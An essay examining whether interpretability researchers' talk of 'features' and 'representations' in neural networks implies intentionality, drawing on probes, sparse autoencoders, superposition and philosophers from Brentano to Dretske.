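# Are "Representation" and "Feature" Intentional Notions in AI Interpretability?

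## What interpretability claims say, and what makes a claim intentional

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training procedure. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers are for, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. They often report that an internal state "represents" something, or that the network has a "feature" for it. Such claims can be read as describing only the network's machinery, or as also meaning that part of the machinery is about something, as a sentence or a belief is. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*.

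The difference matters in a hypothetical example from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Researchers fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb.

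If BERT rejected the sentence because it mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb, then some internal state must differ according to whether a word is a noun or a verb. BERT's verdict must depend on that state, so that BERT would have accepted the sentence if the state had been in its noun condition. The state must also have been wrong about "waltzes". Engineers have tools for finding such a state and testing its effects, but it is harder to establish that the state was wrong, because a number in the middle of a calculation is not wrong by itself. Harding argues that nobody can assess whether the explanation is true or false without some account of what it would be for BERT to represent a part of speech, and to misrepresent one.

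### What researchers measure and change

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes each layer as adding to the lists rather than replacing them. One block in the layer brings in material from other positions in the text, another works on each position alone, and both add their results to a running total. The list at a given layer for a given input is an *activation*. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as vectors and talk about *directions* in that space. A single number measures how far an activation extends along a direction.

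Directions get so much attention because of a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. In the version in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), every concept $c_i$ has its own vector $e(c_i)$, and an activation is the sum $\sum_i e(c_i)$ of the vectors for the active concepts. The same paper describes a well-known 2024 case in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's outputs kept returning to the bridge.

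A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. For example, they collect activations for many words, label each word "noun" or "verb", and test whether the classifier can predict the label from the activation. Most probes are linear, which means they only take a weighted sum of the activation's values. Good accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activation but, as Zhang and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it.

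To study use, researchers perform an *intervention*, which means changing an activation during a run and observing the output. They may set the activation to zero or an average value (ablation), replace it with one from a different input (patching), or add a multiple of a direction to it (steering). Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" until the model no longer favoured "Seattle". The researchers then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which would bring "Seattle" back. Restoring them worked in early layers at the tokens for the name, and in later layers at the final token of the prompt.

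A probe can find only what someone has labelled, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, which typically contains 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Training penalises error in reconstructing the activation, and also penalises total activity across the set so that only a few directions are active for any one input. Researchers name the directions after training. For example, they call a direction a food feature if it pushes the model's output towards tokens such as "Food" and "food".

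Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tools in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across all emotions to get one vector per emotion. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the model's preference for an activity by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. When they changed only the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the emotion readings changed with the danger. They concluded that the vectors track what the prompt means, and they call them representations that encode emotion concepts. The averaging, subtracting and steering are arithmetic, but the step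 from there to "this vector is for the concept *hostile*" needs examining.

### Three marks of the intentional

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as "aboutness". The word comes from the Latin verb *tendere*, and the idea is that a mind is aimed at an object as a bow is aimed at a target. It has no special connection to doing things on purpose. The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". In love, for example, something is loved, and in judgment something is affirmed or denied. He added that no physical phenomenon is like this. If he was right, nothing in a neural network is intentional, since neural networks are physical. But *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a physicalist cannot accept Brentano's claim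 about physical phenomena, because physicalists hold that minds are physical too.

In *Perceiving* (1957), Roderick Chisholm made Brentano's idea easier to test by asking what follows from the sentences people use to report such states.

An intentional claim does not imply that the state it describes is correct. Neither "James believes there are tigers in India" nor its denial implies that there are tigers in India. The diagnosis of BERT depends on this, since "BERT took 'waltzes' for a verb" has to be true even though "waltzes" is a noun.

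An intentional claim can also be true when its object does not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in his tub unless the tub existed. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) defines a representation, in both brains and artificial networks, as an internal state that has content or stands in for something, even something that does not exist, such as an imagined unicorn.

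The remaining mark of intentionality is that swapping one description of a thing for another can turn a true report into a false one. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although Eisenhower was that man. By contrast, "Eisenhower was six feet tall" stays true under either description. Probe scores are also unaffected by such a swap. If every verb in a dataset ends in "-s" and no noun does, a probe for verbs and a probe for final "-s" will score the same, because their labels are the same. But claiming that the network took a word for a *verb* means choosing one of these descriptions, and the score gives no reason to prefer either.

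These marks are better treated as symptoms than as a definition, because there are counterexamples in both directions. Nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did, yet knowledge is surely about things. Seeing is also about things, but if Jimi Hendrix saw Bob Dylan at Woodstock, then he saw Robert Zimmerman, whatever he knew about the name. In the other direction, a statement about a law of nature can become false when one term is swapped for another that happens to apply to the same things, yet a law of nature is not about anything in Brentano's sense. For interpretability, the possibility of error is probably the mark that matters most, because explanations of a model's mistakes depend on it directly.

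Chisholm also saw that people talk about machines in this way, and he took such talk seriously only if he couldn't replace it with a description that avoids intentional terms. "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" looks intentional, but we can say instead, without losing anything, that pressing the keys marked 7 and 5 makes the register produce a slip marked 12. He did not believe that anyone could do the same for "James believes there are tigers in India". BERT's case is harder to place. We might say that the activation at "waltzes" fell on the side of a boundary where the activations for most verbs fall, and that this raised the probability of the verdict "ungrammatical". This describes a mechanism, and it may be all the researcher meant. But it leaves out the word "wrong" and any suggestion that the activation should have been somewhere else.

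### Vehicle and content

A representation's *vehicle* is the thing that does the representing, and its *content* is what it represents. When a thin blue line on a map stands for a river, the line is the vehicle, and the content is that a river runs through a particular place. The line is dry and half a millimetre wide, unlike the river. If the line is in the wrong place, the map is wrong. The philosopher Iwan Williams uses the map to introduce this distinction to interpretability researchers in his essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, and notes that they sometimes use "feature" for the vehicle and sometimes for the content.

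In a network, the candidate vehicles are neurons, directions and patterns of activation, and the candidate contents include dog heads, curves and parts of speech. What a model represents is therefore a separate question from where and how it represents it, and the two may need different experiments. Harding makes explicit that only the vehicle interacts with the rest of the system. The later layers of BERT, for example, receive numbers, not the property of being a verb. A causal account in terms of these numbers is already complete, so anyone who also uses content to explain an output has to show what it adds.

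### Whose content is it?

The map example is misleading in one respect, since a map's blue line means a river only because cartographers and readers use it that way. Words on a page also depend on their users for meaning. For Chisholm, "In German, *Einhorn* refers to unicorns" is a slightly misleading way of saying that German speakers use the word to refer to unicorns. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor call this *derived* intentionality, because marks and noises get it from the people who use them. Those people's thoughts have *original* intentionality, which doesn't come from anyone else.

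Nobody disputes that when a researcher labels a direction in a sparse autoencoder "food", the label has derived content. The dispute is over whether the direction itself is about food independently of the researcher. If it is about food only because the researcher reads it that way, its content cannot explain anything the network did, since the network would have done the same without any interpretation. Explaining BERT's mistake by what it represented "waltzes" as therefore requires content that does not depend on an interpreter.

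Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two kinds of intentionality, on the ground that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection and so has a source outside the person. His argument raises the possibility that training does for a network something like what selection did for animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett holds more broadly that talk of beliefs and desires is a stance people adopt because it predicts well when the physical details are unavailable. On that view, saying of BERT that "it took the word for a verb" could be useful for prediction without describing anything further inside the model. Critics ask how such talk could predict so well if it describes nothing real.

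### Smoke, and a false report of fire

Correlation is the most tempting explanation of how a network's activations could have content without anyone interpreting them. Smoke means fire whether or not anyone notices, so perhaps an activation means *verb* because it occurs with verbs.

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, showed why that is too quick. One cannot say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles," because if he had no measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but Grice observes that one can accept this and still say that the bus is not full, because the conductor has made a mistake. Smoke means fire in the way the spots mean measles, but a shout of "Fire!" is like the bell, since someone who shouts it in a theatre that is not burning has made a false report. If vapour from a stage machine fills the theatre, there is no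 false report, and any error is made by the people who run for the exits.

Fred Dretske tried to explain intentionality by starting from natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire. On his account, a state carries information about a property, or *indicates* it, when a law-like connection links the two, as one links a fuel gauge's needle to the fuel in the tank. Indication has some of the intentionality Chisholm described. A compass indicates where north is but not where polar bears live, even if they live in the same place, because no law connects the needle to the bears. But if a law connects electric current with voltage, an instrument that indicates the current also indicates the voltage, whereas a person can believe that there is a current and have no opinion about voltage. Indication also leaves no obvious room for error, because a state that occurs without the property fails to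 indicate it rather than indicating it falsely.

Loosening the law to a statistical tendency, which is all a probe ever measures, allows for exceptions but does not make them mistakes. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things that are on the right. Yet the wearer's visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's and carry as much information about it. Only the wearer is getting things wrong, so the error cannot consist in a shortage of information. Similarly, if an activation accompanies most verbs and also accompanies "waltzes", something besides the statistical relationship has to make the "waltzes" case a mistake.

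### The question, and two others

A claim of the form "activation A represents property P" can be read modestly or intentionally. On the modest reading, it is true if A depends on whether the input has P and, perhaps, the output depends on A. The intentional reading adds a standard of correctness. A is about P, so it could misrepresent whether an input has P. The question is whether researchers' claims, and the explanations they build on them, ever need the intentional reading, and whether anything about a network could make a claim true on that reading.

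Harding thinks many explanations do need it, but grants that those explanations might all be false. In that case, a full account of BERT would mention its arithmetic and its pattern of inputs and outputs, with no layer of representation in between. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that anyone who explains a network by its features already treats those features as carrying content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think the word "representation" has worked well in everyday engineering without any theory of what fixes content. They think researchers need such a theory when they make larger claims, for instance that models represent the structure of reality.

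The question here is not whether a network is conscious. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute representations of emotion concepts to a model but state that this does not imply any subjective experience of emotion. Some philosophers also conclude that a state can be about something without any accompanying experience. They draw on blindsight, in which patients report no visible difference between two drawings of a house, one showing it on fire, but choose the house that isn't burning more often than chance when asked where they would rather live.

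One can ask about a component's content without asking whether the network has a mind, although Brentano linked the two questions by making aboutness the mark of the mental. Harding discusses only *subpersonal* representation, in which part of a system stands for a property of the input, and makes no claim about what the whole system thinks or believes. Not everyone accepts this separation. Searle holds that a state that could never become conscious is not a genuine mental state, and anyone who extends that condition to all original content would have to settle the question of consciousness first.

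## What researchers mean by "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve in a photograph, and also for an item inside the network, such as a neuron that responds to curves. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* Iwan Williams traces this double use through two influential papers. One is *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They wrote that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", where the features are parts of the network. Elsewhere they mention neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs.

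In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly use "feature" to mean something in the input. They imagine an ideal classifier in which every neuron responds to a single "visual feature", such as a dog snout. But they too switch to using the word for something in the model. Immediately after defining features as certain properties of the input, they give the example of curve detectors, which turn up reliably in sophisticated vision models "and so are a feature".

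Williams proposes to separate the input sense from the model sense by calling the property in the input a content and the item in the network a vehicle. This is nearly right, but a property of the input is a content only if something is about it. A photograph can contain curves whether or not any network is about them, and a neuron is only a component that takes on different numbers. So the word "feature" on its own does not imply aboutness in either sense. If aboutness is implied, it is by the words that relate the two, as in "a feature *for* curves" or "a neuron that *encodes* curves". Definitions of "feature" differ mainly in how they treat that relation, and several ignore it.

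### Defining features by the input

The glossary of *Zoom In* gives the most permissive definition of a feature, "A scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that assigns one number to each input. A neuron's activation and the brightness of the top left pixel both qualify. Elhage and colleagues found this definition too broad because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Olah makes the same complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022. He writes that a car detector seems to pick out something important, whereas a "car and cat detector" looks like an arbitrary mixture.

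One could instead require that people can understand the property. That doesn't obviously exclude the mixture "a cat or a car", which everyone understands. It also makes features depend on what people understand. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, discovers a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. It would be odd to say that the system acquired a feature on the day a chemist worked it out. Olah and colleagues describe a milder case in InceptionV1, where some neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. These neurons puzzled them at first, but they now think the pattern helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

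### Neurons, directions and regions

In the model sense, the simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, but one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these three things have something subtle in common by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared element. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things *polysemantic*.

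Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues more generally against treating single units as representations of human concepts. He says that part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. He then applies these conditions to *network dissection*, a 2017 method that compares the image region where a unit is most active with the region where people marked a concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the combined area. The method counted a unit as matching a concept at a score of only 4%, and even its developers' best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, yet up to 37 units matched "airplane".

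In a follow-up experiment, removing units lowered performance on the affected class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that a network without all 37 airplane units would still recognise airplanes fairly well. This inference is weaker than the rest of his argument, because if units duplicate one another, the network might tolerate losing any one of them but not the whole group. Overlap is also a harsh measure, since a unit that responds only to wings would score badly on whole airplanes. Freiesleben still has good grounds for denying that "airplane" has its own neuron, but he does not show that it lacks its own direction.

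Directions became the standard candidate for features partly because, in some of a network's vector spaces, no individual coordinate is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply the vectors a language model assigns to words by a random invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$ to compensate, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate now holds a different number. Coordinates are special only where the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, and Elhage and colleagues normally use the word "neurons" only for those coordinates.

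Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state that a feature "is simply a subspace", which means a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent in the space of activations. Showing that a given feature is meaningful takes further evidence. This definition doesn't require a feature to represent anything, but it also counts a randomly chosen direction as a feature.

The definition also interferes with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions. If features are directions by definition, the hypothesis cannot be false. It makes a testable claim only if "feature" has its input sense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, state it in terms of concepts. A concept has a direction $\phi$ such that the projection $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ approximately measures how strongly the concept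 is present in the activation $h(x)$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. On the weak version, this holds for some concepts. On the strong version it holds for all of them, so that every activation is roughly a weighted sum

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i .$$

One reason to expect networks to represent properties as directions is that most of their arithmetic consists of weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues note that a later neuron can pick out a property in a single step if the property lies along a direction. Barez and colleagues regard the success of linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders as support for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. They cite algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations, and features spread over several interacting subspaces, as evidence against the strong version.

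It is hard to refute the linear representation hypothesis with such counterexamples, because a defender can always answer that the critic picked the wrong features. Elhage and colleagues say that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that even nonlinear examples can count as linear ones "with more exotic features". Judging the defender's answer requires a definition of "feature" that doesn't already mention directions.

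Elhage and colleagues also explained how directions could account for polysemantic neurons. They built a small network whose input is a list of numbers $x$, and they called each number a feature. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, $h = Wx$, and then computes an approximation of the original list, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises errors on some features more than on others.

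In one case the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The stored directions interfere with one another, because activating one also slightly activates others. But rare features seldom occur together, and ReLU can remove small errors. Elhage and colleagues use *superposition* to mean storing more features than there are dimensions. If large networks do this, a single neuron will contribute to many unrelated directions and look polysemantic.

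Elhage and colleagues rightly call the superposed structure the "ground truth" of their toy model, since they chose the features in advance. They made up the data because nobody knows the true features of real data. The experiment shows that a network can store more properties than it has dimensions, but it cannot show whether images or English text divide into such properties. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition, since they can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

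A direction may also be too narrow a unit. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 form a family, each tuned to a different orientation. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one detector became less active as the next became more active, and together they covered all 360 degrees. If features are directions, these detectors are separate features, but one could also treat orientation as a single feature whose values lie on a circle. To allow for such cases, Barez and colleagues count low-dimensional *manifolds* (curved lines or surfaces in activation space) among the forms a feature can take. Without further conditions, though, "a region of activation space" excludes even less than "a direction" does. A region covering all the activations for cats and all those for cars would qualify.

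### Joining the two senses

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature in terms of both the input and the network, as a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". They hoped this would exclude the mixture of cats and cars, since a network with neurons to spare would separate the two. They admit that the definition is "slightly circular". Because it uses the word "representing", it presupposes an account of what it takes for a network to represent a feature.

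Another problem is that the definition doesn't say what the "sufficiently large" network is trained to do. Suppose engineers train a network only to sound an alarm when it detects a cat or a car. Its last neuron should respond to "cat or car", the mixture the definition was meant to rule out. If the larger network has the same task, this mixture counts as a feature. If it has a different task, the definition excludes the property the alarm network is trained to detect.

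Olah prefers a definition that doesn't refer to the input. He compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the engineer has to work out how the memory divides into variables. Features are then the "independent units" into which a network's activations divide. Other researchers express the same idea by calling features *computational primitives*, the basic steps and quantities of the algorithm that the network carries out. By this definition, anything that works like a variable is a feature, including a counter that records how often a process has repeated, even if nothing in the input corresponds to it.

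But a network may not have one correct algorithm. Researchers have studied small networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They first described the middle of such a network as multiplying sines and cosines, and they checked this against every possible input. A later proposal described it as subtracting one approximate square from another, and an even later one as approximating a trigonometric integral. Each description has its own list of basic quantities. If researchers can't settle the list for a network this small, they are unlikely to settle it for a large language model.

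Barez and colleagues give the most explicit account of how an item in the network relates to something outside it. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression" of that concept. "Expression" allows for features tied to the output, such as a direction that makes a model refuse requests. The definition has a place for content because it mentions a concept, but it requires only that the structure predict and causally influence the concept's presence or expression, which does not make the structure about the concept. In a dataset where only verbs end in "-s", and all of them do, the definition fits being a verb and ending in "-s" equally well, and an experiment that alters the structure need not reveal which property it belongs to. The definition also has no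 place for mistakes. When BERT's verb state is active at the noun "waltzes", this counts only as imperfect prediction under the definition.

| A feature is ... | Does it mention a content? | Is it circular? | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | No | No | Counts "cat plus car" |
| a property people can understand | Only a property that could be one | No | Omits a chemical structure nobody yet understands |
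| a neuron | No | No | Counts the cat-and-car neuron |
| a direction or subspace | No | No | Counts random directions |
| a many-dimensional region | No | No | Counts cat and car activations taken together |
| what a large enough network would give a neuron to | Yes, through "representing" | Yes | Omits "cat or car" in the alarm network |
| a primitive of the network's algorithm | No | No, but it assumes a single algorithm | Gives several answers for modular addition |
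| a structure that predicts and affects a concept | Yes | Partly, for concepts only networks have | Cannot separate "verb" from "ends in -s" |

The entry in the last row is "partly" because Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that people may have no words for. To identify such a concept, one presumably has to find the network's feature first. They are not consistent about this, because they also say that they use "feature" for whatever corresponds to a "human-interpretable concept".

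Researchers acknowledge that the definition of "feature" is unsettled. Olah wrote in 2022 that defining the term satisfactorily is "surprisingly hard", and Elhage and colleagues thought it unwise to commit to a definition too early. Four years later, Joshi and colleagues still find that papers use the word for different quantities, which makes results hard to compare. Barez and colleagues say they "remain agnostic about the precise mathematical form features take". Agnosticism is reasonable in a young science, and biologists studied genes for decades before anyone knew what they were made of. But it means that two researchers who both report "a feature for deception" may be claiming quite different things.

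### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that every variable in a network's computation is a direction, with the claim that each of these directions stands for a single concept people can understand. If this were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and engineers could check a model for dangerous tendencies by going down the list. Olah and colleagues came close to this hypothesis when they proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks."

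Even if features are directions, the claim that each has a single meaning faces problems. It isn't clear what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a compound of breeds such as greyhound and terrier, or "greyhound" could be a refinement of "dog". A network also doesn't have to divide the world into the categories that English has words for. And a repetition counter could have its own direction but still mean nothing to someone who looked only at the texts that activate it. To understand it, they would have to know how the rest of the computation uses the count.

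Another objection is that a network can be disposed to act on information without storing it anywhere as a separate item. Daniel Dennett called this *tacit* representation. A chess program may store the rule for moving knights in its memory, or it may just have machinery that produces only legal knight moves. If a program prefers one move to another after searching two hundred moves ahead, some variable will hold the choice, but perhaps none holds the reason for it. A complete list of the program's variables would then omit that reason, which is what we most wanted to know. Barez and colleagues mention a related view that features are sometimes by-products of the network's circuits rather than the parts that make them up.

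In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory objects to the assumption that there is only one kind of vehicle. He assumes that networks can represent and asks which of their parts do so. He proposes that directions carry some content and distances between activations carry other content. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, components called attention heads compare the activations at different positions in a text by multiplying them together. The similarity between two words can therefore affect the output even though neither word's activation has a direction for "similar to the other one". Mallory also distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of the activations that pass through it.

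He counts a relation between activations as a vehicle only if the network has an operation that is sensitive to that relation. Older recurrent networks compress a text into one running vector and have no operation that compares the vectors of different words, so on his view the distances between word vectors in these networks represent nothing, even if they closely mirror the meanings of the words. If this is right, a catalogue of directions for a transformer would be incomplete no matter how many directions it listed.

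These objections don't count against the weak claim that many properties of the input have a direction, which is all researchers need if they are looking for examples of worrying directions. Guaranteeing that nothing worrying is left requires the strong claim, and the arguments against that claim apply whichever tool is used to find features.

### Does a sparse autoencoder find units or impose them?

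Most catalogues of features come from sparse autoencoders, whose learned set of directions is called a *dictionary*. Suppose a network builds its activations from a fixed dictionary $D^*$, so that $h = D^*z^* + \epsilon$, where $z^*$ measures how strongly each direction is active and $\epsilon$ is noise. Barez and colleagues call an autoencoder *identifiable* if training recovers $D^*$ and $z^*$, apart from the order and scale of the directions. Identifiability can be proved when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. When many directions are similar, as they probably are in language models, different combinations of them can add up to the same activation.

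In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an autoencoder twice on the same activations from one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each run learned a dictionary of 131,000 directions, but only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They found the same instability across three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. A popular design called TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active directions, was less stable than an older one that penalises total activity.

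The figure depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's method, pairs off the directions from two runs and requires a cosine similarity above 0.7, which means matching directions are within about 46 degrees of each other. A feature counts as shared only if both the weights that detect it and the weights that write it back pass this test. Two directions are unlikely to match this closely by chance, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

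Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. According to Barez and colleagues, however, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear across runs, while rare ones vary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that fail to reappear still span, as a group, much the same subspace in each run. It seems that the network determines this subspace and the autoencoder determines how it is divided into features.

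Several groups have tried to make the runs agree, with mixed success. "Archetypal" autoencoders, which build their directions from actual data points, seemed to be much more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the gain to how researchers started and measured the runs. Runs that start from the same place can agree at the end without having converged. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a significant improvement from a different change to training, using a dictionary of 65,000 directions for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Better agreement removes one reason for doubt, but a training rule can also produce agreement by always favouring the same one of several equally good decompositions.

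The size of the dictionary also matters, because one feature often splits into several when researchers enlarge it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for "bank" divides into "investment bank" and "river bank". A network might also store colour and shape separately, with three values of each. Six directions would describe it faithfully, but a larger dictionary could assign a direction to each of the nine combinations. This would look sparser because only one direction would be active at a time instead of two. At the extreme, an autoencoder could give every training example its own direction and reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining anything.

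Training an autoencoder to be sparse can also create exceptions that look like the network's own errors. In what researchers call *absorption*, a feature for words that start with "S" does not activate on "short", because the direction of a more specific feature for "short" already includes part of the "S" direction. A linear probe on the same activation can still detect the initial "S", so the information is present and the gap comes from the autoencoder. Someone who looked only at the autoencoder might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the first letter.

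### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights. The resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, according to automated scores that measure how well a written description predicts when a feature is active.

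A network with random weights can still preserve differences between inputs. The word "salt" produces one activation and "roof" another, so an autoencoder can find a direction for each. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that features from random networks mostly respond to particular single tokens, and seldom to the abstract properties found in the later layers of trained networks. The paper also compares autoencoders for a trained and a randomised version of Pythia-70m, a small language model, using 100 million tokens of text for each, and finds that the two sets of features are only slightly similar. Training therefore does add something new to the activations, but a high interpretability score is poor evidence of it.

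A random network has features if a feature is any function of the input, or any direction. It probably has none under Barez and colleagues' definition, which includes a causal condition. The network's outputs are gibberish, so there is hardly any behaviour related to salt for the "salt" direction to influence.

Even in a trained network, a successful reconstruction does not show that the pieces are meaningful parts. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks us to imagine printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and we could rebuild many words from a common stock of them, but the strips would reveal nothing about what the words mean. As Grindrod says, many autoencoder features are interpretable, unlike the strips, and this counts in their favour.

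He also describes a one-layer model in which four features account for nearly all of the activation at "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. The strongest responds to forms of "grow", and the others to "-ing" endings, to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs connected with the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they hardly break its meaning down into simpler meanings, since one of the four is more or less the word itself.

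### What it means for a network to contain a feature

When researchers say that a network contains a feature, they usually suggest that it is one of a definite number of features that exist in the network before anyone looks for them. Experiments with autoencoders often show only that the network's activations can be divided into those features. Such a division can still reflect real structure in the network, and the features that reappear across autoencoder runs, sizes and designs have the best claim to do so.

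Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge component changed what the model wrote. That result could still hold if a larger dictionary split the direction into the bridge in fog, the bridge as a landmark and the bridge as a word, or if another run divided it differently. "The model contains a Golden Gate Bridge feature" is therefore safest read as meaning that one method found a direction with a certain effect. This reading doesn't imply that the direction is *about* the bridge. To establish that, one would need to show what ties the direction to the bridge in particular, which a count of features cannot do.

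## What researchers mean by "representation"

Researchers usually say that a direction *represents* the Golden Gate Bridge when they mean that it is about the bridge in particular. But they use the same word for claims of very different strengths. In the weakest sense, every activation in a network is a representation, while in the strongest, a model that represents something believes or fears it. Arguments go wrong when they use evidence for a weak claim to support a strong one.

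### Representation as information

Computer scientists first used "representation" for the format in which a machine stores something. For example, a computer represents the number 8 as 1000. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes how machine learning researchers extended this use. A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, which makes it easy to compute the average brightness but hard to tell whether the picture shows a cat. A network that recognises cats turns the grid into a series of lists of numbers that make the answer easier to get, and researchers call each list a representation. Landau and Keren quote an influential 2015 definition of deep learning under which even the raw input is a representation.

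In this sense an activation is a representation simply because of where it is in the network, and experiments become relevant only once someone says what it represents. Baker and colleagues use four properties to sort the concepts of representation found in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for some goal, it may be in a format the system could use, and the system may actually use it. From these properties they define three levels of representation: as information, as usable and as used.

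At the information level, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on, unless the dependence is spurious. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and an activation represents the network's input unless it is the same for every input. This definition suits engineers who want to compare encodings without arguing about whether they are "really" representations. On one theory, the best encoding for a task keeps all the information that matters to the task and nothing else. An activation that also keeps irrelevant detail is still a representation, but a worse one by that measure.

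However, this level doesn't determine what in particular a state is about. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity depends on edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, so at this level they plausibly represent all three. Statistical dependence is also symmetric, so if green leaves represent past sunlight because they depend on it, past sunlight also represents green leaves. And as the prism glasses showed, a state can't misrepresent anything at this level.

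### Useful, usable and used

The retina carries information about which objects a person is looking at. Later stages of vision can't add to this information, but they put it into a format that other parts of the brain can easily read. Baker and colleagues' second level captures this change in format. At this level, a representation must contain information relevant to a goal, in a format that the system could plausibly use. Researchers often treat the success of a linear probe as a sign of such a format. This lets them say how a network *could* perform a task.

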